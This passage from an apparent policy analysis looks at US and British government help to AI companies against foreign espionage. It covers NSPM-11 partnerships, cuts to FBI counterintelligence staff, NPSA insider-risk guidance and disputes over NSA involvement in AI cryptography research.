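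The "willing" condition is also hard to meet at a site with many companies. If OpenAI accepted help with physical security at Abilene, the government's advisers would also need cooperation from Oracle, the companies building the campus, and perhaps a subcontractor that supplies the guards. Any of them could refuse unless its contract required it to cooperate.

The memorandum also orders a roadmap for the government's own advanced AI computing facilities, with "appropriate high security requirements". Agencies could learn from these facilities what a protected AI data centre costs to staff, and pass the lessons on to companies. The memorandum tells intelligence agencies to give priority to collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, and American companies can assume that rival intelligence services have similar orders.

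### What had arrived by December 2026

There is little public evidence that the US government has delivered what it offered. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on Chinese companies that distil American models (NSA, 2026). The advisory fits the aims of NSPM-11, which mentions distillation, but the agencies may have been planning it already. It also helps any company that reads it, with or without a partnership.

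Two months after the deadline, on 8 December, the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The extracts published in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) name no company and do not mention vetting, red-team exercises or data centres, so it is unclear whether the partnership would help a company check a technician.

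The agencies may have delivered much more than this. Neither they nor the companies have much reason to announce a programme for vetting staff who look after model weights, since a foreign service could learn from the announcement which companies had better checks. But this secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a good programme from an empty one. Congress could ask for a few figures that would reveal little, such as how many companies have asked for vetting help and how long they waited for an answer.

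### The FBI's shortage of spy-hunters

The FBI is the main agency that investigates foreign spies inside the United States, but the partnership paragraph in NSPM-11 does not name it. An AI company that finds evidence of espionage still has to call the FBI, which now has fewer people to respond.

Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported for NPR that counterintelligence had lost staff because Trump and the FBI's director, Kash Patel, were concentrating on violent crime and immigration. According to Raw Story's summary of the report, *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026), counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had only 50–60% of their positions filled, and several offices had halved the number of squads. Field offices had made these cuts without a direct order from Patel, by moving agents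 to the new priorities and leaving the vacancies open.

The losses included analysts, which made it harder to open new investigations and interpret evidence. The FBI had also lost more than 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office. Hiring had reduced the net loss to about 650, but a new agent can't immediately replace someone who has spent ten years learning how one foreign intelligence service recruits.

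The staffing figures come from five people who spoke anonymously. FBI records obtained by The Intercept (2026) support the broader claim that the bureau moved staff to other work. They show that 279 FBI employees worked on immigration before Trump took office in January 2025, and more than 6,500 did by that September. That is about one in six of the bureau's 38,000 employees. The records don't show how many of them came from counterintelligence.

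CBS News' *FBI agents fired by Patel worked in counterintelligence* reported that Patel had dismissed about a dozen FBI employees, and that most of the agents among them had worked on counterintelligence cases. An FBI spokesman, Ben Williamson, declined to discuss personnel but called the bureau's counterintelligence work robust. He made that statement before NPR's report and did not address NPR's figures.

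The FBI can still act quickly when a company brings it clear evidence. It arrested the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI four days after staff allegedly found the second device, in the same week that NPR published its report. A shortage of agents probably hurts investigations more when they begin with a vague lead, such as an infrastructure engineer's new friend at a consulate. Agents might need months to learn whether the friendship matters, and an understaffed squad may never start. Companies should therefore keep their own evidence in good order and shouldn't wait for the FBI before limiting a suspect's access.

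AI companies may be making the shortage worse, because every experienced agent they hire is one the government has to replace.

### Britain's reliance on advice

Britain puts more of its effort into public guidance. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, advises companies on vetting, insider risk and the protection of buildings. The NPSA and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly publish guidance for data centre owners and companies that rent space in them. The guidance covers staff, suppliers, physical security and networks, and a company can use it without signing anything or telling the government.

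The NPSA asks employers to assess the harm that someone in each role could do and to match their checks to it, much as the draft SL5 standard does with its five sensitivity levels. The NPSA also stresses supervision after hiring. In a 2013 study of more than 120 British insider cases, its predecessor found that only about 6% of the insiders had joined to abuse their access, while around three quarters had decided to do so on their own after they were hired. The study covered only known cases, so it may have missed well-trained infiltrators.

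In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside power and water. A bill introduced in November 2025 proposed security duties for larger data centres, starting at one megawatt for sites that serve other companies. These duties would fall on whoever operates the building, while the Californian and European rules apply to the company that develops the model. The British approach is better suited to covering guards and technicians, because a developer can impose requirements on them only through a chain of contracts. But an operator may not know which customer's model is running in which hall, or therefore where it needs its most trusted staff.

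Britain's public guidance does not solve the problem of secret files. A British employer generally can't get national security clearance for an employee without sponsorship from a government body, so a purely commercial AI company there would have much the same difficulty as an American one.

### The dispute over the state's role

One argument for involving the state is that a company facing a top state operation has no intelligence files, cannot arrest anyone and cannot threaten the government behind the operation with consequences. RAND also expected companies to need the state's help to reach SL5. The state has its own reasons to help. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, observes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that American national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they do not own and could not replicate.

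Critics worry about what the state will want in return. A dispute in early December 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, gave them an example. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering requiring government clearances for people doing sensitive AI work on cryptography, making it harder for commercial AI users to look for weaknesses in encryption, and getting a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking.

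According to media reports, AI companies had paused their research in this field under pressure from the NSA. The agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology". But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

There is a reasonable case for some of these restrictions. If a model found a flaw in a common encryption method and its developer published the flaw at once, thieves could read bank traffic before engineers had replaced the method. Telling the government first would allow time for repairs. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it might prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it, and outsiders could not tell whether it had done so. The agency that protects the researchers would therefore have its own interest in what they are allowed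 to publish.

Government contracts add to the pressure. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Refusing to join a security partnership would not by itself break that policy, but a company that earns a lot from the Defense Department may hesitate to turn down an offer from the same officials. Because agencies depend on a few suppliers, the largest AI companies have some power to refuse, but smaller companies have much less.

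Secrecy could also weaken protection for whistleblowers. If the government classified a project, an employee who reported its dangers to a California official who lacked a clearance could be committing a federal crime. A company that moves its most dangerous research into a classified programme would therefore need a reporting channel staffed by cleared people from outside the project.

A clearance requirement would affect foreign employees most, because the US government gives security clearances only to its own citizens, with limited exceptions. Even permanent residents whom the company knew well would be excluded. The requirement might affect few people if it covered only a small part of cryptography, but it would remove a large part of the workforce if it covered all work on frontier models. Just Security argues that vetting based on individual risk would let American companies protect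 their models and keep recruiting abroad. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June had already shown that foreign employees can suddenly lose access to a model.

A company can accept government warnings about foreign spies, or let government testers try to break into a data centre, with little risk of giving an agency control over its research. It can set out in writing what the testers may see and how long they may keep the information. Government vetting is harder to separate from control, because an executive who receives a secret recommendation against a candidate will rarely dare to ignore it, even if the company formally makes the final decision.
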